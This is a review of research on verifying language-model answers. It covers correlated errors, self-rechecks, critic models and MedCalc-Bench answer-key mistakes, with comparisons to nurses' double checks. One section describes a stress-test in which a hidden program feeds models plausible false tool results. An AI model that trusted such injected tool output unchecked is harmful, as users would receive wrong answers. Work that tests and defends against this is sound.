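| The same, plus a classifier on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Comparing samples was among the best methods for detecting inconsistent errors and the worst for self-consistent ones, largely because of how Tan and colleagues defined the two groups. The other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because they don't compare samples. In some cases, asking the model about its own answer was only slightly better than guessing. The classifiers did better, but they need training on answers that someone has already marked.

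Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. As model size increased, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of all errors.

A different model often avoided the mistake. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If a checker shared 9.6% of the solver's misreadings, fewer than 2% of the answers that pass the check in the example of a hundred solutions would be wrong.

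A checker of word problems will probably do worse than the 9.6% suggests, for two reasons. First, the figure excludes questions on which Llama made the same error only some of the time, and a checker that reads the problem once could still repeat those errors. Second, the questions came from trivia and school science, where a model may get a fact wrong because of something particular to its training that another model needn't share. In a word problem, both models read the same sentence, which may itself cause the error.

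### A model's own rechecks

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often these checks change anything. They collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from four open-weight models and had GPT-5 label the steps. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of a solution.

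Long and colleagues divided these steps into two kinds. In a "rethink", the model re-examines an assumption or tries another approach. In a "recheck", it tests a result it already has, for example by repeating a calculation or checking a constraint. Rechecks made up 40–58% of such steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions, and about 85–95% of them only confirmed the earlier result. Kang and colleagues (2025), whom Long and colleagues cite, found that checks made after a model reaches an answer also rarely change it.

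Good rechecks can also have a high rate of confirmation. If only one intermediate result in 20 is wrong, even a perfect check will confirm 95% of them. Judging the checks would require knowing how many of the confirmed results were wrong, and Long and colleagues' labels do not include this. The researchers did find that they could steer models away from rechecks that past cases suggested were unnecessary, which shortened solutions by up to a fifth without reducing accuracy. The skipped rechecks would evidently have caught few errors that mattered.

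The likelihood ratio suggests one explanation. Many rechecks repeat a calculation from the same starting point, so they can catch only slips in carrying it out, and these models make few such slips on short calculations. A rethink can revise the set-up itself, but Long and colleagues deliberately left the rethinks alone.

### When the tool is at fault

Recomputation works well when the set-up is right and something goes wrong later. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) created this situation in *When Tools Lie*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematical problems and tools for solving them. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible false one.

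Both models answered every graded problem correctly when they weren't given a false result, but with one, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%. Requiring the models to reconsider before submitting a final answer returned accuracy to 100% for both. Optional checks helped little, with accuracy between 79% and 85%, mainly because the models often didn't use them. When they did, they nearly always reached the right answer.

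In one trial, Sonnet asked a tool for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It worked out 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, noticed the conflict and called the tool again, which then returned 16. The expression and the value of x were right, so any correct recomputation would disagree with the false result. But when the set-up is wrong, a recomputation that repeats it gives the same wrong answer. If Sonnet had entered x = 4 by mistake, the tool would have returned 30, and any other calculator given the same input would also have returned 30.

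Recovery was easier than it would often be in practice, partly because the problems were easy enough to do without a tool. The false result also appeared only once, so repeating the same call gave the true value. Models did this in 11 of the 55 graded trials with a compulsory recheck. A tool with a permanent bug would return the same false value again, so the calculation would have to be done somewhere else. Models did make a different call in 39 of the 55 trials.

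### Current models

Lu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. On simple word problems, stronger models now rarely fail together. Tieman and Markou had to leave GSM8K out of an analysis of five-model groups because all five models failed on too few of its problems.

Harder problems still produce shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition-mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), every model was wrong. Voting could not have given the right answer to those problems, since a vote can only choose an answer that some model has given. When Chen estimated the same figure from how often pairs of models failed together, the result was only about 2%, so testing checkers in pairs can make a large panel look safer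 than it is. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys, which would make all 67 models appear to fail, and newer models may solve others.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) compares set-up and calculation more directly. Models wrote programs to answer questions about diagrams of graphs, which are points joined by lines, and had to list the lines before calculating anything. In one version of the test, 101 of the 506 programs Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote were wrong. In 75 of those, the list of lines was clear enough to compare with the diagram. Of these 75, 53 computed the right answer for a graph the model had misread, 9 made a mistake in the calculation for a correctly read graph, and 13 did both. Redoing the calculation would not have corrected the 53. Reading lines off a picture is harder than reading numbers in a sentence, so the proportions probably don't apply to word problems.

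#### Simulations of the wrong problem

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from engineering simulations. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write input files for MOOSE, a program that solves physical equations numerically. Each of 220 requests described a physical situation in words, so the model had to choose the equations, coefficients and boundary conditions. MOOSE then did all the arithmetic. An expert had written a reference file for each request.

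Many files ran without trouble but solved a different problem. Among the files that ran, the share was 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 57–68% for the other four models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). All five models had reasoning switched off, so they may do better in normal use. The most common faults in a related test were wrong coefficients and wrong boundary conditions. Of 63 faulty files whose results Song and colleagues could compare with the reference, 56 gave a solution that was off by more than 1%.

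Song and colleagues also built a checker that reads the equations from a file and compares them with a specification, without using a language model. When they altered the expert files in 1,313 ways that changed the physics, it flagged 1,286 and approved none of the other 27. They then tested whether its reports helped models correct their own files. In normal use there is no expert specification, so each model first wrote its own from the request, and the checker compared the model's file with that.

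For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, the files ended up worse when the model was given the checker's reports than when it was asked to check its own work. GPT-5.4 mini's files got worse in 35 cases, and 28 of them followed the same pattern. The model had misread the request when writing the specification, the checker correctly reported that the file didn't match the specification, and the model then edited the file to match, which introduced errors where the file had been right. A check with a ratio of 1 gives no information about an error, but these checks, though exact, led the model to add new ones.

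The checker helped GPT-6 Sol, and correcting the specifications made it help the other models too. Song and colleagues kept the checker the same and corrected the interpretation of the request in each specification, fixing a third of the mistakes, then two thirds, then all that they could. The reports became more useful at every step, and after the last one they were more useful than the self-check for all three models.

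## Medical calculators: wrong inputs, formulas and answer keys

A medical calculator is a standard formula or scoring rule that turns facts about a patient into a number. One estimates kidney function from age, weight and a blood test, and another adds up points for the risk factors of someone with chest pain. As with the pump rate, a wrong formula or input gives a wrong number even when the arithmetic is right. Researchers have tested language models on these calculators and graded the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately. They have also found set-up errors in the programs that produced the answer keys.

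### MedCalc-Bench

Most of this work uses a set of 1,047 problems for 55 calculators, which Khandekar, Jin and colleagues introduced in *MEDCALC-BENCH* (2024). Each problem consists of a patient note, about 530 words long on average, and a question whose answer is a single value. Of the calculators, 36 use an equation and the other 19 use a list of criteria that each add points. Most equation answers count as right if they are within 5% of the reference answer in the answer key, but scores and dates must match it exactly.

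Khandekar and colleagues sorted wrong answers into knowledge errors (a wrong equation or rule), extraction errors (a wrong fact taken from the note), computation errors and a few other errors. In one extraction error, GPT-4 recorded no earlier blood clots for a man whose note describes old and new clots in his lungs. In one computation error, it calculated a cholesterol level as 215 − 10 − 385 ÷ 5 and got 142 instead of 128.

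GPT-4 was the best model they tested. It answered the problems once from memory and once after seeing a solved problem for the same calculator:

| Share of all answers | From memory | After a solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38% | 51% |
| Knowledge error | 35% | 20% |
| Extraction error | 19% | 13% |
| Computation error | 8% | 16% |

Computation errors doubled when GPT-4 was given an example, but the example is very unlikely to have made its arithmetic worse. Khandekar and colleagues counted only the first error in each answer, so an arithmetic mistake that followed a wrong formula was recorded as a knowledge error. With the example, GPT-4 used the right formula more often, so more of its arithmetic mistakes were counted as computation errors. GPT-4 also classified the errors, and a manual check of 200 cases found that it was right in 89% of them.

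### Grading every step

A final number can be close enough to be marked correct even when the method behind it is wrong. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated problems and regraded answers to the other 940. A language model judged the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final number, and an answer counted as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

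One problem concerned a man with a blood sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527. Very high glucose lowers the sodium reading, so doctors correct for it. The correct calculation here was 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2, but the model being tested wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used too small a coefficient and did not subtract 100 from the glucose, two mistakes that partly cancel. The original grading accepted any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, so it marked this one correct.

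The arithmetic in that answer is correct, and the judge passed it. Wang and colleagues had the judge assess the arithmetic separately, showing it the model's working but not the reference formula, so this check only repeated the calculation. The judge found the mistake at the formula stage, where it had the correct equation for comparison.

The 19-point fall overstates how many right answers were reached by a wrong method, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance. An answer with two decimal places now had to be within 0.005 of the key, so some answers were marked wrong only because they were imprecise. The judge was also less reliable on inputs than on formulas. On 46 answers, it agreed with experts 90% of the time about the formula and 78% of the time about the extracted values. Two experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on both.

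### What running code repaired

Wang and colleagues then tried several remedies on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and counted every type of error in each answer. In one version the model wrote code for Python to run. In another it received the formula from a library of calculators. They also had the model criticise and revise its own solution.

| Method | Wrong formula | Wrong value from the note | Wrong unit conversion | Arithmetic |
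|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solution | 757 | 301 | 204 | 426 |
| Self-criticism | 818 | 370 | 46 | 101 |
| Code only | 776 | 416 | 181 | 91 |
| Formula only | 211 | 213 | 107 | 318 |
| Code and formula | 170 | 237 | 83 | 74 |

Using code removed almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors, but wrong formulas rose slightly and the model took more wrong values from the notes. Supplying the formula prevented far more set-up errors than using code did, but far fewer arithmetic errors. With both code and the formula, 237 answers still contained a wrong value from the note.

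Self-criticism also worked well on arithmetic and badly on formulas. It reduced unit errors too, but the number of answers with a missing input more than doubled, from 308 to 716. The reported accuracies imply that Llama got 73 of the 940 problems completely right before revising its work and 61 afterwards.

In a separate comparison, code and formula together reached 64.7% accuracy. Removing the code lowered this to 53.1%, and removing the formula lowered it to 25.6%.

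### Mistakes in the answer key

The people who built MedCalc-Bench also had to set up each calculation. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values and medical professionals corrected them. A program for each calculator then calculated the answer. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) examined all 55 programs and reported more than 20 errors. Wang and colleagues had found other errors when they removed the 108 problems.

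| Calculator | Mistake | Correct version | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOMA-IR (insulin resistance) | Multiplies by a unit conversion factor | Divide by it | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Charlson index (long-term illnesses) | Looks up liver disease under a misspelt name | Add points for liver disease | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Child-Pugh (liver disease) | Molecular weight of bilirubin entered as 548.66 | 584.66 | Krohn-Grimberghe |
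| Caprini (risk of blood clots) | Adds a point for every woman | Only for pregnancy and certain obstetric conditions | Wang and colleagues |
| QTc (heart rhythm) | Key in milliseconds | Seconds, as the question asks | Wang and colleagues |

The Charlson program looked up liver disease under the misspelled key "liver_diease", which never had an entry, so it added no points. If a patient's other illnesses score 4 and the liver disease should add 3, the program returns 4 instead of 7 on every run, and anyone who adds up the points it lists also gets 4. The inverted conversion multiplies instead of dividing, which makes a value 36 times too high when the factor is 6. The bilirubin mistake, two swapped digits, shifts a converted value by only about 6%, so it changes the score only for patients near a threshold.

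Rerunning the code reproduces the wrong key because the set-up error is in the code. Tests that took their expected answers from the existing programs would have passed for the same reason. Krohn-Grimberghe found these errors by comparing each program with the original medical publication, a clinical guideline or the documentation on MDCalc, a website that doctors use for such calculations. The published Charlson index, for example, gives points for liver disease, but the program gave none. Krohn-Grimberghe also wrote tests for every calculator and used language models to help review the code.

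Some of the corrections were updates, such as a 2022 conversion factor for fentanyl patches, so the older program may have been correct when it was written. Others fixed broken file paths, which stop a program from running rather than produce a wrong number. But several errors did change the answer key. The misspelling lowered the reference score of every patient with liver disease. In APACHE II, which rates how ill an intensive-care patient is, a mismatch between two names removed the points for chronic ill health.

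Wang and colleagues had already discarded every APACHE II problem because of a different error. The program gave 4 points for an oxygen measurement that should earn 3. Two careful reviews had found different faults in the same calculator, so finding one error is weak evidence that no others remain.

#### How much of the key was wrong

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. They found errors at each stage. GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one item twice. One question applied the sodium correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

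To get the estimate, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answer each problem from only the note and question. It could search the web for the scoring rule and use Python for the arithmetic. They ran it five times per problem and generally kept an answer only if four runs agreed, which left 887 of the 1,047 problems. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the key by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs agreed that the question had no valid answer.

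Physicians who had seen neither answer then worked out 50 of the cases where Gemini and the key disagreed most. They agreed with Gemini in 37 cases (74%) and with the key in 10 (20%). Because the cases were chosen for their large disagreements, the 20% is a poor guide to the key's overall accuracy, but the result suggests that Gemini's answer was usually better than the key's when the two disagreed.

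Gemini disagreed with the physicians in 13 cases, even though its runs had mostly agreed with one another. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that all five runs may contain the same misreading of a scoring rule. Only one physician worked on each case, so some of the 13 disagreements may be due to a physician's mistake.

A wrong answer key affects training as well as test scores. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original key and the other for matching Gemini's answers. Late in training, the first copy, which had been rewarded for some of its errors, averaged 38% on the 50 cases that physicians had answered, and the second averaged 52%.

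### Supplying the formula

Doctors normally look up these formulas, so Krohn-Grimberghe gave them to the models. On a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench with 1,100 problems, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could use Python without being told to, which may have raised the starting figure. On a sample of 275 problems, the related GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5%.

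The formulas came from the benchmark's own programs. Krohn-Grimberghe corrected the key where possible, but if the same mistake remained in both a formula and the key, a model that followed the formula would get credit for a wrong answer. Even so, the gain was large enough that recalling formulas was almost certainly a large part of the difficulty.

A formula doesn't help a model choose the right inputs. One note gives a man's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out, as 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The emergency value was the relevant one, but GLM-4.7 used 1.0. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine:

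(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine).

For a 51-year-old weighing 49 kg, the formula gives 30.3 mL per minute with the emergency value and 60.6 with the clinic value. Using the clinic value, which is the wrong input, therefore doubles the estimate of kidney function.

Krohn-Grimberghe added instructions for choosing the right visit, but GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose only to 82.0%, with 198 answers still marked wrong. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model, tried those 198 problems and matched the key on 140. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 disagreements to the model and 19 to the key or the grading, and could not settle the other 10. Of the 19, ten came from the APACHE II mismatch and four from conflicts between the units in the note and the key.

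So a third of the strong model's apparent failures were probably not its own errors. But all 58 cases are disagreements with the key. If GLM-4.6V's answer had contained the same mistake as the key, it would have counted as correct, and the problem would never have reached GPT-5.2-Thinking.

### Calculators written by a model

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models. GPT-5.5 looked up the rule for each calculator and wrote a program for it, which the system reused for every patient. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read each note and filled in the inputs. The system got 86.7% of the 1,100 corrected problems right, compared with 69.5% when a trained Qwen3-8B answered without the programs.

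In October 2026 this was among the best reported results, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, had reached 86.2% using Python. Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one input that Qwen had extracted wrongly. In the other 66, the inputs were right and the error was in the program's rule, rounding, units, dates or answer format.

One score for patients with chest pain counts high cholesterol as a risk factor. A patient's note didn't mention high cholesterol but said that the patient took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers it. Qwen recorded no high cholesterol, an extraction error that made the score 4 instead of 5. Qwen extracted 97.5% of individual inputs correctly, but some scores need more than a dozen inputs, and one wrong input can change the total.

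One of the program errors occurred in converting a dose of hydrocortisone into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. GPT-5.5's program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It calculated 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25 = 4.89 mg, instead of the answer key's 6.03 mg.

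Zhong and colleagues tested each program on eight random solved problems and let GPT-5.5 repair it up to four times. Given correct inputs, the finished programs were right 94.9% of the time, compared with 74.5% for programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the rules or making repairs. But the tests could miss an error in a line of code that none of the eight problems used. The expected answers also came from the benchmark, so any mistake left in them could have led GPT-5.5 to change a correct program to match a wrong answer.

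### When a second person checks a dose

Nursing students make similar mistakes. *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?* found that the most common mistakes were misunderstanding the question or missing key information in it, following the wrong steps, and not knowing how to convert units. Some students also didn't consider whether their answer was realistic.

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, recommends independent checks for selected high-risk drugs and tasks. Its *Independent Double Checks* gives an example of priming in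 which a nurse holds up a syringe and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

An independent check should catch more errors, because a nurse who has heard "5 units" may see what she expects to see, while one who has to work out the dose can arrive at a different number. ISMP notes that two people rarely make the same random slip in a calculation, but that a confusing label or an unclear order can mislead both of them, even when they work separately.

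The trials and reviews provide little direct evidence on whether independence itself makes the difference. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared checks by one nurse with checks by two in a simulated case. According to ISMP's summary, the nurses came from emergency and critical care, and the simulated patient had sepsis. Single checks caught 9% of dosing errors and double checks caught 33%. Single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks caught it 100% of the time. A nurse can identify a wrong vial by reading its label, but to notice a wrong weight-based dose, a nurse has to calculate it from the patient's weight.

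In other studies in ISMP's summary, detection rates varied widely with the checking task. Independent checks caught 95% of errors in two pharmacy studies. If that held everywhere, a second check would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, however, a second nurse with a general checklist noticed only 15% of cases in which a drug was meant for a different patient. When the checklist included a step to verify the patient's identifying details, detection rose to 80%. Both groups had a second nurse, so the gain came from having that nurse check a specific piece of original information.

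The evidence from hospital wards is even weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks were better than single ones. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no such link, and the third measured only whether staff carried out the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of the results cannot show how much independent checking helps.

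A record of a double check doesn't show whether the check was independent either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 publications and found that nurses were less likely to follow the rules when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads or had no colleague available. They warn that a documented check may really have been a joint confirmation. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to check together.

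The audit by Ye and colleagues allows a rough comparison, with a model in place of the second nurse. They first showed Gemini the key's answers, extracted values and rules and asked it to look for faults, and it flagged 26.6% of the problems. Gemini then answered the problems without seeing the key, and its answers put 27.3% in doubt. Seeing an answer evidently did not make Gemini accept it. But Ye and colleagues had asked for criticism, whereas a nurse who announces the dose invites agreement. The similar totals could also come from different sets of problems.

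More checkers may only repeat the same calculation. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which doctors use to set the chemotherapy dose. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all calculate or confirm it, while nobody checks whether the order is for the right day of the treatment cycle.

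## Critics that read the problem again

In the simulation by White and colleagues, a second nurse caught far more errors when the checklist named a specific detail to verify. Similarly, a critic can check a solution to a word problem by looking in the problem for the words that supply each quantity and condition the solution uses.

In the contact-lens problem, for example, the critic would need to notice the word "pair". A different model may do so even though the model that wrote the solution may misread the question again. A critic can also solve the problem before it sees the solution, so that the solution cannot influence its reading.

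### Explicit strategy verification

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested this kind of check on problems with a known trap. They took problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and JEEBench (based on India's engineering entrance exam). A language model then changed one condition in each problem, producing 635 pairs of original and altered problems.

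In about half of the pairs, the method that solves the original problem gives a wrong answer to the altered one. The researchers recorded this wrong answer, called the trap, in advance. In the other pairs, the original method still works but the correct answer changes. Including both kinds shows whether models have trouble with any altered problem or mainly with those that need a new method.

One original problem asks for a comparison with the distance Brian covers in seven days, and its answer is 35. The altered version asks for a comparison with the distance he covers in a single day, so the correct answer is 245. The original method still gives 35 for the altered version, which is wrong even though every calculation is correct.

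#### How the check works

Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each wrote four solutions to every GSM8K problem, and two of them did the same for the other sets. If all four solutions gave the same answer, that answer was accepted without a check. Otherwise, a checker received the problem and one solution for each different answer, but was not told how many solutions gave each answer.

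For each solution, the checker had to quote word for word from the problem every given the method relied on, and mark it as matching or mismatched. It also had to state whether the conditions for using the method held, find the first step where the solutions disagreed, and call each solution sound or flawed. A short program then chose the answer. A solution qualified only if the checker called it sound and marked no mismatch or violated condition. If several qualified, the program chose the one with the most votes. If none did, it kept the majority answer.

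Votes are evidence too, so a verdict should overturn them only if it is stronger evidence than they are. Agrawal and colleagues expressed this as a condition on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of the verdict > odds that the majority answer is right ÷ odds that the challenger is right.

On a development portion of GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time, and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time. A critic's verdict therefore needs a likelihood ratio above 32.4 to justify replacing a three-vote answer with a one-vote answer. If the votes split two, one and one, replacing the two-vote answer with a one-vote answer requires a ratio above 9.7. In a tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

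#### The solver and a stronger model as checkers

The researchers ran the check once with each solver judging its own solutions and once with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 117-billion-parameter reasoning model, judging them. Both runs used the same prompt, solutions and rule. In a third version, gpt-oss-120b had to work out which solution, if any, was correct and explain its choice freely.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
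|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, accuracy | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks itself | −3.3 points | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Always choosing a right answer if there is one | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 |

On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong answers and made 57 correct ones wrong, while gpt-oss-120b with the structured check corrected 61 and made 2 wrong. The loss from self-checking on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the losses on the other two sets probably are not. The likelihood ratios for the structured check explain most of the difference between the two checks, but they cover only problems on which the four solutions disagreed.

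| Checker and problems | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver itself, GSM8K | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 |
| Solver itself, MATH-500 | 56.3% | 43.3% | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GSM8K | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 60.8% | 5.2% | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, JEEBench | 25.0% | 0.5% | 48.9 |

With a ratio of 1.6, a self-check can reasonably break a tie on GSM8K but should never overturn a larger group of votes. The rule allowed it to, which is how it replaced so many right answers with wrong ones. Most of the stronger checker's changes were justified. Its results were weakest when the vote was three to one, but even then it corrected 10 GSM8K answers and made only 2 right answers wrong.

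These ratios cover all errors, but the traps test set-up errors directly. Of 145 solutions that had fallen into a trap, gpt-oss-120b approved 2. That figure overstates how well the model catches these errors, because it was one of two models that had to solve each altered problem correctly before the researchers accepted the problem. The researchers did not filter the original problems this way, and the structured check still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on those.

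#### Quoting the right words and misreading them

In one altered problem, Sara earns nothing for her first four mowings. A solver checking its own work quoted the relevant clause: "$4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first 4 times". It then marked the clause as matching a solution that used 4x, which pays her for every mowing, and approved the solution. For ten mowings, Sara should earn $24 under the clause, but the solution gives her $40.

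Another altered problem shortened the first leg of a relay to 380 metres but left the runners' times unchanged. The self-checker correctly wrote that the first runner covers 380 metres in 60 seconds, but it still approved a solution that rescaled the time to suit the new distance.

Agrawal and colleagues looked at 41 self-checks on problems altered so that the old method fails. In 83% of the checks, the checker discussed the changed condition and still approved a solution that misused it. The requirement to quote evidently led the checker to the right sentence, but the checker then repeated the solver's mistake when working out what the sentence meant for the calculation.

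#### Free-form judging did better

The researchers designed the structured check themselves and expected the quotations to help. But free-form judging by the same model scored higher on all three sets, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, and used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The lead on GSM8K comes from only seven problems, but the other two leads are well supported.

The structured check did worse mostly because it approved too few solutions. On JEEBench it approved only a quarter of the right ones. In 138 cases the majority answer was wrong and another solution was right, and in 109 of these the check approved nothing, so the wrong answer stayed. Loosening the rule for interpreting the verdicts did not help, because the checker had marked the right solutions as flawed. The researchers could not establish why.

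The form's one use is that it could help someone repair a solution. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b attributed the error to a misused given in 76% of the solutions that fell into a trap, compared with 56% of wrong solutions to problems without one. However, the label is far from specific, and it was no more reliable than chance on JEEBench.

#### When every sample agrees

Both kinds of check ran only when the four solutions disagreed. This saves money, but it leaves any mistake that all four share unchecked.

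| Solvers and problems | Cases with four matching answers | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| Small solvers, GSM8K | 867 of 1,170 | 2.0% |
| Small solvers, MATH-500 | 375 of 976 | 4.0% |
| Small solvers, JEEBench | 78 of 772 | 46.2% |
| Large solvers, GSM8K | 1,082 of 1,170 | 0.1% |

The large solvers, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were unanimously wrong only once in 1,082 cases, so skipping the check is sensible there. On JEEBench, agreement was rare and a poor sign of correctness, since 36 of the 78 unanimous answers were wrong. These rules skip the check for unanimous answers, so even a perfect checker could not have corrected those 36.

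### Finding the misread step

Agrawal's checker could compare solutions that disagreed, but a critic often has only one solution and must find any mistake in it.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. Misunderstanding the question caused 29% of the errors, and slips that a calculator would catch caused 13%. The models chose the right step 43–55% of the time, compared with 18% for random guessing. These models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

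When the models flagged the wrong line, they tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, but showed no such tendency with calculation or unit errors. Perhaps this is because the critic accepts the solution's opening lines and objects only when a later result looks strange. In the university problem, such a critic might pass 6S = P and then flag the result of 300 professors and 50 students. That warning would still be useful, but correcting only the flagged line would leave the wrong equation in place.

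Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and finding the error in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 83% of the problems but found the first wrong step in only 45% of the solutions. When it was also given a correct solution, its score fell to 30%, although the other five models improved.

Critics show a similar gap between kinds of error when they check longer solutions. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), most critics were best at recognising calculation errors and generally worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

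#### Scoring steps without the question

Developers also train critics called process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and use the scores to choose between solutions or to train other models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these critics often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It traces this partly to the training data, in which even wrong solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious mistake.

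In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed small reward models only the solution, without the problem, and the scores changed little. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem in four collections. Average accuracy was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no selection was made. Most of the gain therefore came from judging the solution by itself, which cannot show whether an equation fits the problem.

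The reward models used the problem when it was provided. Replacing its numbers with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the problem did, especially on GSM8K. The models may therefore detect a solution that uses 800 where the problem has 400. A wrong relationship between correctly copied numbers is harder to detect this way.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results on harder mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and human experts supplied the correct verdicts. Each model's share of correct judgments was higher than its share of correct steps. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so each model must have caught some of its own mistakes. But a critic can catch some mistakes and still be too unreliable to overturn a vote, as the ratio of 1.6 shows.

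### Solving the problem before reading the solution

A critic that has seen a solution may be inclined to agree with it, like the nurse who has heard "5 units". In a small example from *ProofCouncil*, a system in which several models work on open mathematical problems, one critic kept the history of earlier attempts and at seven stages accepted versions of a proof that human referees judged incomplete. A fresh critic without that history rejected every version (*ProofCouncil*, 2026).

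The critic can also write its own solution for comparison. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a correct reference solution helps. They planted errors in solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and asked models to identify the faulty step and the type of error, or to say if the solution was correct. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% without a reference to 76% with one.

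The reference helped much less if it used a different method from the solution. For solutions that used an unusual method, GPT-4o scored 43% without a reference, 53% with a conventional one and 74% with one that used the same method. Critics without a reference also raised false alarms about unusual methods. In one problem, a merchant can earn 2.5% on $5,000 of jewellery or 1.2% on $8,000 of electronics. One solution correctly calculated that the electronics would need to earn 1.56% to match the jewellery, but GPT-4o marked this as a calculation error.

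Li and colleagues therefore had the model build a reference tailored to each solution by answering questions step by step, which improved detection. But the large gains above came with references known to be right. A reference that the critic writes itself may contain the same misreading as the solution.

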